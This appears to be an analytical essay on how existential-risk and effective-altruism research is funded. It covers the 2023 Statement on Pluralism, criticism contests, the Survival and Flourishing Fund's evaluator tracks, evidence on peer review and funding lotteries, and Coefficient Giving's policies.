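In May 2023 the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held a workshop on pluralism in the field, and 18 researchers then signed a Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies. Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated the statement and was its main author. Several signatories worked at institutes that took EA money, including Anders Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute, Thorstad at the Global Priorities Institute and Jehn at ALLFED. Thomas Meier, who directed the publicly funded centre in Heidelberg, also signed, but Cremer and Kemp did not.

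The signatories wanted the power to support research to be "distributed among the community rather than allocated by a few actors and funders". They argued mainly that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to show that any one approach is right, so the field should pursue several. They also expected disagreement to produce new ideas, and thought that reducing the risks would require broad political coalitions. They wanted more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology and peace studies, and more researchers from outside the United States and Northern Europe. They accepted that these changes would cost money and cause conflict, and that influential people would have to give up some power.

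But they did not say who belongs to "the community", how its members would divide the money, or what funders should stop supporting to pay for the change. They called their account a rough sketch.

Readers on the forum criticized this vagueness. One asked for "whitelists and blacklists" stating which neglected ideas deserve another look and which should stay neglected. Halstead, who had also challenged "Doing EA Better", thought such appeals to diversity were attempts to fold effective altruism into left-wing movements. Taken literally, he wrote, "differences are a strength" would mean recruiting more homophobes and Trump supporters, which the signatories plainly didn't want. He added that effective altruism makes up less than 1% of the movements that try to do good, so making it more like the rest would leave the world with fewer perspectives.

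Futerman replied that the statement was about existential risk studies, not effective altruism, and that its signatories did not look like people who wanted a left-wing takeover. Futerman agreed that any community has to exclude some views, but trusted a more pluralistic community to draw the line better than the signatories could in advance. The statement's vagueness was meant to open a discussion. When the first reader pressed for specifics, Futerman suggested borrowing vulnerability and exposure from disaster research, and developing a conservative political philosophy of existential risk in the tradition of Edmund Burke.

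Another commenter, who knew CSER's internal discussions, said that the most assertive dissenters tend to crowd out quieter ones. Futerman admitted to being "quite loud" himself and hoped that giving more people the power to fund work would help.

Halstead was right that the statement gave no criterion for which views to include. It may not need one if funders can agree on a fair procedure, such as a lottery or a set of evaluators who disagree with each other, although someone still has to choose the evaluators. Halstead's experience supports part of the critics' case. He wrote that by objecting he was "setting my precious social capital alight", so the critics were not alone in fearing a penalty for dissent.

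### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | Problem it could ease | Problem it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting, in which a donor lets others choose grants | One funder's taste decides who gets money | The donor picks the people who choose |
| Lottery among good proposals | Rankings favour familiar views | Someone still decides which proposals are good |
| Multi-year or endowed grants | Grantees fear losing the next grant | The donor still picks the grantees |
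| Outside peer review | Insiders judge their friends and rivals | Reviewers may dislike unusual work |
| Disclosure of funders and conflicts | Readers can't tell who paid | Selection and self-censorship continue |
| Barrier between donor and grant decision | The donor has a stake in the findings | The money still comes from the same fortune |

The table omits whistleblower protection because it would help people expose misconduct inside an organisation, such as a grantmaker punishing a critic, but would do little for an applicant who never learns why their application failed.

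### Paying for criticism

The movement's best-known experiment was a 2022 contest for essays criticising it. The organisers set aside $100,000, according to *Announcing a contest* (2022). They received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to the best 31.

People could win money for criticising effective altruism's main institutions, even anonymously. The largest award, $25,000, went to two pieces on how GiveWell and other effective altruists handle uncertainty in their estimates. A review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive won $20,000. A critique of the $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform won $5,000, as did an anonymous critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism's work. Several judges had ties to the Centre, and judges with conflicts of interest recused themselves.

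The judges gave much less to attacks on the movement as a whole. The top winners and runners-up shared $100,000, of which $10,000 went to the two essays the judges classed as broad criticism of effective altruism. This fits the complaint in "Doing EA Better" that the movement is more open to shallow critiques than deep ones, though the judges may have received fewer good deep critiques. Thorstad won $1,000 for an essay on pessimism about existential risk, and the judges liked a reader's rebuttal enough to award it $1,000 too.

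It is unclear what the criticism contest changed. The judges weren't sure that the winning critique should alter GiveWell's recommendations. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who had read 170 entries reported dozens of new points, but said most people repeated old ones, some dating from 2011. The judge thought the repetition could mean that the movement doesn't respond to critics, or just that critics don't read each other.

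*Prizes for EA red teaming* suggests that FTX's funding of the contest was the reason it did not continue. If so, a crypto donor paid for a contest that passed over an essay about the dangers of crypto donors.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for challenges to its views on AI. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that it drew 135 entries. When a reader asked whether the winning entries had made the funder less worried about AI, Schukraft replied that they had not changed the judges' views very much. A critic who wanted influence more than money would have found this answer discouraging, although the entries may not have deserved to change the judges' minds.

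Prize winners are also paid only after they have done the work, and most entrants get nothing, so a researcher who depends on grants still needs someone to pay their salary while they write.

### More evaluators, same donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone further than most funders in dividing evaluation among different groups. In 2024 it added two small panels to its main one, a Fairness Track for work on empowering the disempowered and a Freedom Track for work against concentrations of authority. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that values associated with the left or the right are hard to represent through consensus, so each value gets evaluators who hold it. This partly answers Halstead, because the fund named the values it wanted and included some that appeal to the right.

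The fund expected each small panel to recommend between $2 million and $4 million in 2025. The Freedom evaluators recommended $14 million and the Fairness evaluators $1.8 million, although the evaluators often considered applications meant for other tracks (Survival and Flourishing Fund). The extra panels helped some applicants. A Cornell laboratory for responsible AI got $170,000 on the recommendation of the Fairness evaluators alone, and ALLFED got $30,000 on the recommendation of the Freedom evaluators alone. But most of the money still went to AI, so using evaluators with different political values did little to vary the subjects funded.

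In 2026 the fund added separate rounds for three new themes, including climate change, each with its own expert evaluators. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million for climate work, at least 12 times what it recommended in 2025 for catastrophic risks other than AI and biology. Kemp had complained that longtermists neglect climate change, so the climate round might please him. But it is also open to projects such as carbon capture and alternative energy, and much of the money may go to work that has little to do with catastrophe. The fund expected to announce the results by the end of November (Survival and Flourishing Fund).

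Tallinn still has a great deal of control. Almost every applicant first needs a small grant from a "Speculator", someone Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. Some evaluators also return from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve evaluators, and three of those six served again in 2025. A researcher who thinks a billionaire should not shape the field would have little reason to change their mind.

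The fund's matching pledges are closer to what Cremer wanted. Tallinn promises to match donations from others up to a limit, and applicants who accept money on these terms get a boost in their evaluation. With one-to-one matching, an institute collects the full pledge only if other donors give as much. This encourages institutes to rely less on Tallinn without the sudden loss of income that Cremer's rule could cause, but the other donors may well be effective altruists too.

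### What research on funding suggests

The evidence for outside peer review is poor, though it is the obvious remedy for a field in which many grantmakers and applicants know each other. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of how scientific funders choose projects. Reviewers of the same proposal often disagreed, and their scores were weak or useless predictors of citations. They could perhaps tell sound proposals from flawed ones, but had trouble ranking the best.

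Reviewers may also prefer safe projects. One study of the European Research Council found a bias against applicants with a history of risky research. Such reviewers might reject even more existential risk research than donors do. Applying would also take longer. Schweiger and colleagues report that scientists spend about 25 to 50 days on a proposal. With success rates of 10% to 25%, that comes to 100 to 500 days of work per funded project.

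In a funding lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, the only judgement they seem able to make, and a random draw picks the winners. Funders in New Zealand, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom have tried this. At the British Academy, early results suggest that applicants became more diverse after the lottery began, possibly because people outside the mainstream thought it was fairer (Schweiger and colleagues). This is the most relevant finding for researchers who don't apply because they expect rejection, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have attracted the new applicants.

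A lottery might reduce the imbalance in the earlier example, in which a donor funded 30 researchers with outlook A and 10 with outlook B from 50 of each. Suppose reviewers who mildly favour outlook A accept 45 of the A proposals and 30 of the B proposals, and a lottery then awards 40 grants. On average, 24 would go to A researchers and 16 to B researchers, so A's share would be 60% instead of 75%. The reviewers' preference would affect only which proposals entered the lottery.

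Longer grants are a better remedy for self-censorship, because a researcher with five years of funding can publish criticism long before the next decision. They may also improve research. Schweiger and colleagues cite a life sciences study which found that programmes rewarding long-term success led to more breakthroughs than short grants with fixed goals. Coefficient Giving already makes some long grants, including $68 million to Epoch AI over three years (Coefficient Giving).

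An endowment would remove the need to renew grants. An institute that spent 4% of its endowment a year would need $10 million to produce $400,000, roughly the shortfall ALLFED reported in November 2025. Few donors will commit that much to a group they can't later drop, but Buterin did with his unconditional gift to the Future of Life Institute.

### What Coefficient Giving changed

Coefficient has mostly moved away from shared decisions. When it changed its name in November 2025, it turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can support separately. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, its staff accept that this may divide the money between causes differently from how they think best. The change gives donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna more influence, but the same staff still investigate the grants.

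Coefficient also sped up its decisions in 2026. A typical grant for AI safety or biosecurity now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation (Coefficient Giving). An unusual project now needs fewer supporters inside Coefficient, but fewer people might notice if a grantmaker is favouring a friend or holding a grudge.

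Under a policy change in October 2026, any shares produced by Coefficient's investments in AI and biosecurity companies will normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, and Coefficient will keep no financial interest in the companies (Coefficient Giving). This addresses one conflict of interest, but the policy does not cover shares that donors or relatives of staff own themselves, which were the main source of the conflicts described earlier.

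### The case for letting donors decide

Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended donor discretion in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He thought philanthropy was exactly right for "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but would not win a vote or attract a market. Cari Tuna made a similar point to Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy. She said philanthropists are freer to take risks because governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders.

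AI safety is their best example. Berger recalled that the subject seemed "really weird" when his organisation took it up about ten years ago. A public vote or a panel of established scientists would probably have rejected it, leaving many critics of effective altruist money without a subject they now study.

Full-time grantmakers may also know more than a rotating panel. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient needed so many experienced staff when the Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people like him for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the fund's evaluators mostly respond to applications, while Coefficient's staff also look for gaps and recruit people to fill them. The grantmaker knew of private information that counted against some of the fund's grantees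 and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them.

Private information can improve a decision, but applicants can't correct errors in information they can't see. Experts also make mistakes. Another commenter in the same discussion thought Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

Berger and Tuna make a good case that somebody should be free to fund strange ideas without asking permission, but they don't show that so few people should have that freedom. A commenter in the 2021 dispute wanted more funders who were less inclined to defer to each other. Each donor could then keep complete discretion, and Moskovitz would not have to hand his money to a committee whose grants he expects people to blame him for.
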